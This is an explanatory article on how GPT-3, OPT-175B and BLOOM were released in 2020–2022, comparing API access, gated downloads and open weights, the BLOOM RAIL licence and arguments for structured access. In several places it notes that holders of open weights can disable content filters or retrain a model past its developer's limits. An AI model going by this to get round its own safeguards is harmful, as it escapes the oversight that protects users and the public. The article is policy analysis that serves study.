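# BLOOM and the 2022 debate over openly releasing large language models

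## How GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM were made available

BLOOM is a large language model that BigScience, an international research collaboration of about a thousand people, released on 12 July 2022. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, coordinated the project, and the French state provided the supercomputer. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced two years earlier. Anyone who accepted BLOOM's licence could download it, whereas OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 only through its own servers. Meta sent OPT-175B, a model of the same size, to researchers whose applications it approved.

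AI researchers disagreed at the time about whether developers should publish such models. Much of the disagreement was about what people can do with their own copy of a model but not through a remote service.

### Models, weights and APIs

A language model estimates how a text will continue. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a probability in the light of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of these estimates:

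p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

To write, the software picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the step.

The model learns the probabilities during training. According to *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, by the French national research organisation CNRS, the model predicts the next word of a real text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's parameters. After billions of such corrections, the parameters hold everything the model has learned, and these learned numbers are called its weights. BLOOM has 176,247,271,424 of them, stored in 329 gigabytes of files, according to its model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a model (BigScience, 2022).

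A developer can let outsiders use a model without giving them those files. With access through an application programming interface (API), users send text to the developer's servers and get the model's output. The developer can log each request, limit how many a user makes, filter the results and close the account. Irene Solaiman, who was first author of OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, compared ways of giving access to AI systems in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman points out that some APIs allow only queries, while others also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the user supplies. Even then, the altered model stays on the developer's machines.

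People who have the weights have no such limits. They can examine the numbers inside the network while it processes a sentence, as researchers do to try to find out why a model answers as it does. They can retrain the model on any data they like, run it on their own computers so that nobody else sees the prompts, and keep an unchanged copy for as long as they want. They can also switch off a content filter, probably without the developer ever knowing. Solaiman notes that downloadable models support more thorough research but also make misuse harder to track and safety controls easier to disable.

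API access limited how well Meta's researchers could compare GPT-3 with their own model, OPT-175B. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, could not reproduce GPT-3's published results on one reading-comprehension test through OpenAI's API. On a test of recognising hate speech, GPT-3 scored far below OPT-175B (0.354 against 0.759 in one setting, where 1 is perfect). They guessed that the large amount of unmoderated social media in OPT-175B's training data may have helped it, or that the API may have added safety mechanisms that the original GPT-3 did not have. They could have tested the second explanation directly if they had had GPT-3's weights.

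People who had a model's files still needed the hardware to run it. Hugging Face estimated that BLOOM required eight A100 graphics processors, which are expensive data-centre hardware, and it offered a hosted version to people without them.

### GPT-2 and EleutherAI

OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, over nine months. When it announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million-parameter version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, call this a staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and studies the risks between steps. OpenAI worried in particular about fake news, impersonation by email and automated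 abuse on social media.

During the nine months, OpenAI arranged for four research partners, including Cornell University and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, to study the model. Its staff also monitored online forums for signs of abuse. They found people who discussed misusing GPT-2, but none who seemed able to do much with it, and they acknowledged that states and skilled criminal groups would be harder to spot. Students at two universities had independently rebuilt GPT-2. One student decided not to publish his copy, while a group at the other university published theirs. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could reproduce the results.

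EleutherAI, a decentralised collective of researchers, published its models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in full rather than in stages, along with the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text for training language models. Its largest model, with 20 billion parameters, came out in 2022. According to EleutherAI's paper *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the only larger model of its type then open to the public was GPT-3, which cost money to use and had private training data. The largest model whose internals researchers could examine themselves was about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

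### GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) launched its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for which customers had to request access. Applications built on GPT-3 had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI asked who the end users would be, how open-ended the application was and how its makers planned to deal with misuse. It said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. Customers could fine-tune the model on their own examples. Academics had a separate programme, which began with a very small number of researchers and had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020. Access later widened, and *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) describes both the API and a web page for trying the model as available to the public.

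OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. It made the model available only through an API, except to Microsoft. In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. OpenAI named five sources of training data (the web archive Common Crawl, a second set of web pages, two collections of books, and Wikipedia), which together came to about 500 billion tokens, but it did not release the processed text.

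An API also lets the developer withdraw a model from everybody at once, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-3. OpenAI gave six months' notice in *GPT-4 API general availability* that the original GPT-3 models would shut down on 4 January 2024. It automatically switched applications that called these models by name to newer replacements. Customers who had fine-tuned a GPT-3 model lost their version and had to train a new one on a different base. The replacements did not last either. OpenAI scheduled their shutdown for 28 September 2026 in *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, and by that November it no longer listed them among upcoming retirements. Scientists now have no ordinary way to repeat an experiment on the GPT-3 of 2020.

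### OPT-175B

Meta AI announced its model on 3 May 2022 in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The OPT models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Meta let the public download the versions with up to 30 billion parameters straight away and promised to release the 66-billion-parameter version soon after. OPT-175B was a gated download, meaning that Meta gave the weights only to applicants it had approved. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories could apply.

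Meta explained in *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) how it chose who could download the model. It gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or industrial laboratory email address, and described their planned research in detail. A staff member then checked the form by hand before the applicant received a download link. By 26 July, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested the model, and Meta had admitted 668 entities in 49 countries, about 300 of them universities. That is roughly one for every seven requests, but Meta was still admitting applicants gradually, so the ratio does not show how many it rejected.

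The smaller models were easier to get, but the same terms of use covered every size. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) limited use to non-commercial research and prohibited use for military purposes, surveillance or biometric processing. The licence ended automatically if the user broke the terms, and Meta could revoke it at any time by giving notice. Revoking it took away the right to use the files but did not remove the user's copies. Meta also could not be sure that recipients would not pass the files on. Solaiman sees this weakness in gated downloads generally, although she still considers the gate a real barrier.

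Meta released other material about OPT-175B more freely than the weights. It published the training code and a logbook in which its engineers recorded their work day by day. The run used 992 A100 processors, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Companies had mostly kept such details private. Zhang and colleagues also listed the datasets behind the training corpus, which included parts of the Pile and an archive of Reddit discussions. *Data Portraits* (2023), a paper on documenting training data, observes that Meta hosted no copy of the finished corpus. Outsiders would have had to collect the parts and repeat Meta's filtering to approximate it.

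### BLOOM

BigScience began in May 2021 as a one-year project, after GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, had awarded it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers founded it and soon opened it to others. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) reports over 1,200 registered participants, hundreds of whom contributed directly to something the project released. Participants were volunteers or had an arrangement with their employer. They divided the work among 30 groups, on subjects from data governance to model design, and wrote a common ethical charter. The *BLOOM* paper counts 38 countries among the participants, while Hugging Face's announcement gives more than 70.

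Public money paid for most of BLOOM. In *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), Hugging Face estimated that the public computing grant was worth €3 million. BigScience's model card instead gives $2–5 million, which is roughly what the same work, including preliminary experiments, would have cost on rented cloud machines. The two figures measure different things, so they need not agree. The final training run took 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, on 384 A100 processors.

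BLOOM can write in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience made it an open-weight model, so any person or institution could download the weights without being screened, provided they accepted the model's Responsible AI License (RAIL). The license permits commercial use but forbids thirteen kinds of harmful or inappropriate use. BigScience also released five smaller models and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved every 5,000 steps during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to follow how an ability or a bias develops. BigScience released the source code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without restrictions on use, and also made public the training logs and the engineers' chronicle of their problems.

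BigScience gave up most of its power to withdraw the model. The *BigScience RAIL License* (BigScience, 2022) grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to users who keep to its terms. It reserves BigScience's right to restrict use that breaks them, "remotely or otherwise", but BigScience has no obvious way to do that once someone has downloaded the weights. Hugging Face still offered the weights in 2026, and the page showed nearly 12,000 downloads in the preceding month.

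### How much of ROOTS is open

BigScience restricted access to the training data more than access to the weights. It trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus that combines 498 datasets. About 62% of the text came from sources that participants had chosen and documented, and the rest came from OSCAR, a processed crawl of the web. Some data owners had permitted use only within BigScience, and some of the text contained personal information.

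The *BLOOM* paper reports that the project could directly distribute 223 datasets, a little under half by count, after weighing licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, describe releasing even these only to people who commit to the project's ethical charter. Researchers who needed the whole corpus could apply to join the group that had access to it.

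Everyone else could search ROOTS without downloading it. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes a public search engine over the entire corpus. The engine masks most personal details and returns passages of at most 128 words, which makes it impractical to reconstruct the corpus. Searches with it have shown, for example, that BLOOM should not be tested on XNLI, a standard set of language-understanding questions, because XNLI overlaps with the training data. A bug also left some test material in GPT-3's corpus. OpenAI analysed the effects itself, but outsiders could not check its analysis because they had no access to the corpus.

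Solaiman classifies BLOOM as "fully open," which she defines as having every component downloadable and none gated. BLOOM's weights and code come close to meeting that definition, but ROOTS, its training dataset, does not.

The table compares the terms for the three full-size models.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) | BLOOM (July 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Not public; API access only, apart from a licence to Microsoft | Approved researchers, on request | Anyone who accepts the licence; intermediate checkpoints too |
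| **Training data** | Sources named; processed text private | Source datasets named; no copy of the final corpus | 223 of 498 datasets for those who accept the ethical charter; full corpus on application; public search |
| **Code** | Training code not public | Public | Public, under Apache 2.0 |
| **Training records** | Not public | Public logbook | Public logs and chronicle |
| **Permitted uses** | Applications that OpenAI approves, including commercial ones | Non-commercial research | Commercial and other uses, outside the licence's list of forbidden ones |
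| **Could the developer withdraw access?** | Yes, for one customer or for all; OpenAI retired the original models in January 2024 | It could end the right of use at any time, but not recall copies | Not from users who keep to the terms; no practical way to recall copies |

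## The case for open release: accountability, access and a licence against harmful uses

BigScience's participants thought people outside a company should be able to check how its language model works and what went into it. Thomas Wolf, a co-leader of the project and co-founder of Hugging Face, complained in WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists’ concerns* (2022), an Associated Press story, that OpenAI gave no details of how it filtered GPT-3's training text and did not let outside researchers see the processed version. He considered the data more important to recent progress than the models. Someone who gets a false or insulting answer through an API can record it and vary the prompt, but cannot look up the training texts behind it.

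Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher and ethicist at Hugging Face, told MIT Technology Review in *Inside a radical new project to democratize AI* (2022) that BLOOM would probably produce inaccurate and biased text too. But she said people would be able to examine its strengths and weaknesses because everything about it was in the open.

The participants also cared about who would be able to examine the model. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explained the release plan in *Social Context of LLMs*, two weeks before BLOOM came out. Language models affect many people who had no part in building them, and these people may see problems that the developers miss. BigScience therefore wanted members of language communities to be able to study the model wherever they lived and whoever employed them. Meta's application process for OPT-175B, which favoured published researchers with institutional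 email addresses, would have served this aim poorly.

Chris Emezue, an intern at Hugging Face and a researcher at Masakhane, an organisation for African language technology, called the inclusion of African languages in training an important step. Hugging Face had held workshops with African researchers to look for usable texts, such as the records of local authorities and universities. The hope was that researchers in poorer countries could skip the expensive training and spend their effort on adapting the model. Adapting it to the Niger-Congo languages, a family that includes Swahili and Yoruba, would have taken a lot of work, because they made up little of BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS. According to Piktus and colleagues, they supplied 0.48 of its 1,584 gigabytes, or 0.03%, against about 30% for English.

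Teven Le Scao, who co-led BLOOM's training, discussed the dangers of language models with *MIT Technology Review* and said that "Pandora's box is already wide open". He thought the best anyone could do was give researchers good conditions for studying the models. Wolf likewise told *Nature*, in *Open-source language AI challenges big tech’s models*, that access to a model was essential to responsible machine learning. This argument assumes that a downloadable model adds little to the dangers of models that companies already run behind an API, and advocates of tighter control dispute that assumption.

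### The Responsible AI License

The participants considered some uses of BLOOM unacceptable. They first discussed a non-commercial licence, as Meta had chosen for OPT-175B. According to Jernite and colleagues, the participants dropped the idea because they could not define a commercial application, and because whether a use was commercial often had little to do with its risk of harm. A ban on commercial use would stop a firm from selling a translation tool, for instance, but not a volunteer from running a harassment campaign.

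Instead they restricted particular uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) had proposed that developers write such restrictions into their licences, so that they could enforce them in law where legislation did not yet reach. Danish Contractor, one of the proposal's authors, volunteered for BigScience and helped write BLOOM's RAIL. Its thirteen forbidden uses fall roughly into these groups:

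- **Harming particular people:** exploiting minors, harassment, impersonation, spreading personal information or verifiable falsehoods to hurt someone, and manipulating people through vulnerabilities such as age.
- **Judging people:** fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, discrimination by protected characteristics or by predicted personality, and any use in law enforcement, the courts, immigration or asylum.
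- **Medicine:** giving medical advice or interpreting medical results.
- **Undisclosed machine text:** publishing the model's output without stating that a machine wrote it.
- **Anything illegal.**

Jernite and colleagues say the list of prohibited uses drew on the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act. Some uses are prohibited more because the model is unreliable than because users might have bad intentions. For example, a doctor might ask BLOOM in good faith to interpret a test result, and BLOOM may well get it wrong. The list does not mention weapons, although Meta's licence for OPT-175B ruled out military use.

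Anyone who shares a copy of BLOOM, publishes a fine-tuned version or hosts the model for others must include the licence's restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with users. They must also supply a copy of the original licence and mark any files they changed. Otherwise they may set their own terms, including a price. The licence's definition of a derivative includes a new model trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. The restrictions do not apply to BLOOM's source code.

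The licence provides few remedies. BigScience reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses and to update the model electronically, and it asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The licence sets out no penalties or complaints procedure. A copyright owner could presumably sue a violator for infringement, since the permission to copy BLOOM is subject to the licence's terms. BigCode, a later project that trained models to write computer code, made this explicit in its own licence, which makes complying with its list of forbidden uses a condition of the permission.

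### Objections to the licence

No technical barrier stops a user from ignoring the licence, as MIT Technology Review noted when BLOOM came out. BigScience would also have trouble detecting violations, because a developer can hardly track what people do on their own machines, as Solaiman observed of downloadable models in general. Contractor described the licence as an experiment in self-regulation until laws catch up.

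Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, criticised the drafting in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. He was discussing a version that BigScience had adapted for other models, but the clauses he quoted are also in BLOOM's licence. He imagined that BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the company's version to harass him online. He could not tell from the text whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether the company had to. The company must make the restrictions enforceable, but the licence does not state by whom, or whether anyone has to enforce them. Mitchell suggested that a stronger licence would oblige companies further down the line to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and would give victims of abuse a right to sue.

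The licence's makers deliberately left enforcement optional. In the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, they explained that each licensor decides whether to act, and that the mere possibility of action deters misuse. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, added that licences spread norms. Developers who choose a well-known open-source licence know what conduct the community expects of them, and he hoped that the restrictions on AI models would become equally familiar as developers passed them on. He also saw an advantage in every later distributor being able to enforce the restrictions.

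This is a reasonable account of how a company with a legal department might behave. Mitchell, too, thinks a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well on people a court can reach. The account is much less convincing for anonymous harassers or fraudsters, whom the licence would have to stop if it were to replace the control OpenAI had through its API.

Some users worried instead that the licence forbade too much. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public discussion on Hugging Face, a researcher objected to the duty to label machine-written text. He worked on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking sentences, which might one day help people evade censorship, and a label would give the message away. A BigScience member promised to discuss the point with others. The RAIL Initiative's general advice to users with a harmless but forbidden purpose is to ask the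 licensor for an exception. BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a collaboration of a thousand people that was already winding down in June 2022, so it is unclear who could have granted one.

There was also a dispute over the word "open". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI systems in 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. BLOOM's licence does not meet this definition, and its makers never claimed that it did. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* includes a table showing that open-source licences have no restrictions on use. The makers introduced the name OpenRAIL for licences that let people use, change and redistribute a model free of charge as long as the restrictions stay attached. Under this scheme, Meta's licence for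 OPT-175B could count as a RAIL but not as an OpenRAIL, since it allowed only research.

Alek Tarkowski, strategy director of the think tank Open Future, thought it more important to ask whether the old definitions still suited AI. In *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, he suggested that responsible licensing might become a form of open licensing. He also reported the view of John Weitzmann of Wikimedia that restrictions on use do not work. A commenter in the Open Source Initiative's forum, under *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, argued that BLOOM's restrictions mainly affect the freedom to use the weights. BigScience had published so much else under Apache 2.0 that anyone with enough computing power could train their own model. But repeating BLOOM's training exactly would have required access to all of ROOTS.

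### How many developers adopted such licences

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted licences on Hugging Face, where developers publish models in separate repositories.

| | Repositories under a RAIL | Share of repositories with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2022** | 209 | 1% |
| **January 2023** | 4,035 | 10% |
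| **January 2024** | 41,700 | 24% |

By January 2024, only Apache 2.0, with 38%, was more common than RAILs. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences, so many of the most popular models did not use them.

BLOOM accounts for little of this growth. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under a licence adapted from BLOOM's, and image generation became the most common application of models under RAILs. Anyone who published a modified version of Stable Diffusion had to keep the restrictions, so many of the 41,700 repositories probably carry a RAIL because the original model did, not because their owners weighed the alternatives. The figures also do not show whether users obey the terms.

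McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it, which ordinary open-source licences did not address. The researchers, who include Contractor, Muñoz Ferrandis and Jernite, favour the licences but consider the number of versions a problem. They compared seven and found 22 kinds of restriction. Nearly all seven cover discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts, but only some cover medical or military uses. A developer who combines several models may have to obey the strictest terms of each, so the researchers call for standard clauses.

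### Who could run BLOOM

The licence let almost anyone download BLOOM, but few people had a computer that could run it. BLOOM's files store each parameter in 2 bytes, so the weights alone take up

176 billion × 2 bytes = 352 billion bytes = 352 GB

The model's size of 352 GB is nearly the same as the 329 gigabytes on the model card, which are binary units of 2³⁰ bytes. Each A100 processor that BigScience used for training has 80 GB of memory, so a user needs at least five to hold the model, plus some room for the computation itself. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022), a study of how well language models grasp implied meanings, used sixteen A100s with 40 GB each.

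Adapting the model is harder still. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, calculated that ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters would take almost 3,000 GB of memory, more than 35 large A100s provide, because the software has to store a correction and other working values for each parameter. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, but they still have to run the full model.

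A user with a single processor could keep the weights in ordinary memory and load them one layer at a time. Borzunov and colleagues estimated that this would take at least 5.5 seconds per token, even with the weights compressed to 1 byte each, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens would take at least nine minutes.

Hugging Face's hosted version let people use BLOOM without the hardware needed to run it. But users of a hosted model see only what the host chooses to return, a drawback that BigScience's participants had criticised in GPT-3. Unlike with GPT-3, BLOOM's licence lets anyone else set up a rival service.

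Borzunov and colleagues, who worked at Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities, built Petals to avoid this drawback. It splits BLOOM among volunteers' computers, each of which holds a few consecutive layers. The user's computer converts the prompt into lists of numbers and sends them to a volunteer who has the first layers. The volunteer's machine runs those layers and returns the result, which the user's computer forwards to the next volunteer. After the last layer, the user's computer calculates the probabilities for the next token and picks one. Because the intermediate results pass through the user's computer, researchers can inspect them. They can also train small additions to the model on their own machines without changing the volunteers' copies.

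With graphics cards of 8 GB each, the system would need 352 / 8 = 44 volunteers for one copy of BLOOM. Compressing the weights to 1 byte each halves that to 22. The compression did no visible damage, as BLOOM's average score on three standard tests was 70.3% with the compressed weights and 70.1% without. In a trial with 14 private and university servers across Europe and North America, Petals produced about 0.8 tokens a second, more than four times the best speed of the layer-by-layer method but only a fifth of the speed of eight A100s in one place. The user needed 12 GB of ordinary memory and no graphics card.

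Petals has its own weaknesses. Volunteers who hold the model's first layers can reconstruct the user's text, so Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust. A faulty or malicious server can return wrong results, and people can use the network without contributing a machine. Developers were still working on the system in 2025, when *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* described an attempt to improve how Petals picks a chain of servers.

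BigScience's smaller models needed none of this. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* ran the versions with up to 3 billion parameters on an Apple laptop chip. Most of the people BigScience wanted to reach could use BLOOM only through these smaller versions or on somebody else's server. Open weights made Petals and independent hosting possible, but they did not give poorer institutions the same access as rich ones.

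### Audits of BLOOM and its data

The ROOTS search engine is a good test of Wolf's argument about data. BigScience participants built it to find exact strings anywhere in the corpus and to rank 2.2 billion short passages by how well they match a query, as a web search engine does.

Piktus and colleagues used ROOTS, BLOOM's training corpus, to follow up a known bias. Earlier researchers had asked GPT-3 to continue the words "Two Muslims walked into", and 66% of the continuations mentioned violence. 4 of BLOOM's 10 continuations mentioned guns or death, but ten samples are too few to rank the two models. Anyone can run such a test through an API, but Piktus and colleagues could also search the training data for "Two Muslims", which researchers could not do for GPT-3. Many of the passages from OSCAR, the web crawl, were about violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia and scientific papers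 were more varied. This suggests where the bias came from, although it does not prove it.

"The ROOTS Search Tool: Data Transparency for LLMs" also examined what BLOOM had memorised. BLOOM could complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appears in at least 47 places in ROOTS, but not a line from *Macbeth* that appears in at least 7. Someone outside the paper's team used the search engine to find the overlap between ROOTS and XNLI.

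People can also look up their own names and flag passages that invade their privacy or infringe their rights. This accountability was incomplete because BigScience's arrangements for governing the data ended with the project, and the flags would help only if someone later used the same data under the same agreements.

For a study of BLOOM's carbon emissions, the researchers needed more than the published files. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, started with the electricity that the processors used in training. They multiplied the hours by the maximum power of an A100 and by the emissions of the French grid:

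1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kW × 0.057 kg/kWh ≈ 24.7 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent

Most earlier estimates for language models had counted only the emissions from the training computation. Luccioni and colleagues also measured the supercomputer's consumption when its machines were off, idle and training. About 54% of the power went into the training computation. The rest kept the equipment running and added 14.6 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Manufacturing the hardware added roughly another 11.2 tonnes, for a total of 50.5. All the experiments of the BigScience project together produced about 124 tonnes.

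"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model" reports that a hosted copy of BLOOM answered 230,768 requests over 18 days. About three quarters of the electricity it used went to keeping the model in memory, whether or not anyone was using it.

All three researchers are among BLOOM's authors, and they could measure the training cluster's power consumption because they had access to the supercomputer. An outsider who downloaded the weights could not have repeated that measurement. They measured the hosted copy on a rented Google Cloud machine with sixteen A100s, which an outsider with enough money could also have done. Outsiders also used the published numbers. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers recalculated the emissions of BLOOM and OPT-175B as if both had trained on the average American grid, to compare them fairly with their own models. *The Environmental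 Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) used BLOOM to check a method for estimating the emissions of models whose developers disclose little. The method gave 220 tonnes, compared with a published range of 50 to 80, because it relied on the wrong location and electricity supply.

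## The case for restricting access: misuse and loss of control

OpenAI gave three reasons in June 2020 for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing it. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few organisations besides big companies could have run them, and an API would give smaller organisations access. The third reason was misuse. OpenAI could not predict what people would do with its models, so it felt "inherently safer" to widen access gradually than to publish a model it could not withdraw if it proved harmful.

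Anyone with the hardware can host an open model for people who cannot run it themselves, as Hugging Face did with BLOOM, so size alone did not require OpenAI to keep its weights private. Revenue and the risk of misuse both gave it reasons to do so. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason influenced the policy, but the argument about misuse does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

### What a developer loses by publishing weights

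A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, see how people use it or correct the copies they hold. During its first two years of running GPT-3 itself, OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found users advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

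OpenAI also changed its mind about limiting the length of GPT-3's output. It had set the limit because people behind earlier propaganda campaigns had written long articles by hand. A trial with longer texts showed that the limit made little difference to how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading material were the greater danger. It could then adjust its rules for every user. BigScience, by contrast, had to settle BLOOM's thirteen forbidden uses before the release and could not add another for people who already had the model under the old licence.

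OpenAI did not break down its figure of hundreds of abusers, which excludes any it failed to notice. The figure shows that monitoring catches some misuse, but it does not show what share.

OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that it and Microsoft had cut off several groups of state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing. This is probably the best evidence for API access, although this restriction only helps as long as the hackers cannot download an equally good model elsewhere.

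Openly released models are also harder to correct. An API provider can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once. BigScience could publish an improved BLOOM, but the licence only requires users to make reasonable efforts to switch, and someone who found the fault useful could keep using the old version.

### Structured access

Six months before BLOOM came out, Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford turned such practices into a general proposal. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers should let people use a model remotely without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it.

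Shevlane's argument starts with the dual nature of a file of weights, which is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use to write or sort text. A developer who shares information can decide only how much to reveal. Shevlane thought no amount was right for a technology with both good and bad uses, because users learn either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose developers at Microsoft worried about its offensive replies. They published the model but held back the last piece of code for producing text. Users could not use the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

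Structured access combines limits on use with protection against changes to the model. A developer can limit use through software, such as a content filter, or through the procedure for getting access. For instance, a developer that does not want a model to diagnose patients could turn away customers who plan to use it for that, without having to remove medical texts from the training data. BLOOM's licence also forbids using the model for medical advice, but BigScience did not vet users.

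The protection is needed because a user with the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer had ruled out. Shevlane reviewed ways to prevent this on the user's own computer, such as encrypting the weights or designing the model to fail when someone changes them. He thought this would be difficult and preferred to keep the model on the developer's servers.

Shevlane also proposed a way for outside researchers to audit models. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the network's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to share what they learned about how to copy the model. This would have addressed some of the complaints BigScience's participants made about GPT-3, but in 2022 it was still a proposal, and it relies on the developer to build the service and keep the model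 running. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models less than two years later.

In response to the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power, Shevlane argued that open release does not share out that power. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how others use it. He distinguished two meanings of "democratising" AI, wide use and collective decisions about use, and argued that publishing a model can serve the first at the expense of the second. He also doubted that the weak would benefit most, because using some tools requires authority over others. Anyone can buy handcuffs, for example, but mainly the police have the authority to use them, and an employee who obtains surveillance software cannot make the boss submit to it.

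BigScience is a test of this argument because its participants decided collectively what people should not do with BLOOM, then released it in a way that left them almost no means of enforcing the decision. Without outside institutions, though, structured access leaves a company to decide alone who may use its model, which is not democratic either. Shevlane accepted this and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also imagined a shared hosting organisation for laboratories that could not afford to run their own API.

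### The deployment practices of June 2022

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all offered language models through APIs, published joint recommendations on 2 June 2022, forty days before BLOOM's release. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) advises developers to ban harmful uses such as spam, fraud and fake grassroots campaigns, and to enforce the bans with rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring. It also advises them to evaluate their models, document known weaknesses, consult people from diverse backgrounds and treat output reviewers well. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support, as did Percy Liang of Stanford, whose centre had recently proposed a review board for release decisions.

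The three companies hoped that the principles would be useful however a developer released its model. BigScience could follow many of them, and in some respects, such as documenting its training data, it went further than the companies. It could not follow the advice on enforcement, because a developer cannot impose a rate limit on a model that runs on someone else's computer.

Neither these recommendations nor Shevlane's chapter mentions BLOOM, and OpenAI explained its API a year before BigScience started, so all three arguments are about large models in general. Solaiman discussed BLOOM by name as an example of full openness, and warned in the same passage that openness can enable dangerous uses and make controls hard to enforce. But Solaiman was comparing ways to release models, not arguing against BLOOM's release.

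### Meta's intermediate position

Zhang and colleagues at Meta wanted outsiders to have OPT-175B's weights. They argued that scientists could not study bias and toxicity properly without full access, and that sharing the model would save others the energy of training their own. But they restricted it to non-commercial research so that people would measure its limitations before companies used it widely.

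Their own tests supported this caution. They gave the model the openings of 10,000 texts and sampled 25 continuations of each. OPT-175B was more likely to produce toxic language than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a matching one that contradicts the stereotype, OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2 (lower is better). OPT-175B did worse on gender, race, age and most other categories, but better on religion. The two models were about equal on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes.

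Zhang and colleagues again suspected that the social media text in the training data was to blame, though hidden safety mechanisms in OpenAI's API might also have improved GPT-3's results. They had taken no measures against toxicity because they wanted to replicate GPT-3. They concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment", whereas BigScience allowed commercial use of BLOOM from the first day.

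Meta, however, required approval only for OPT-175B. Its release plan let anyone download the smaller models, which had up to 66 billion parameters, so a spammer willing to ignore the non-commercial terms could use one of those instead of applying for the largest model.

### GPT-4chan

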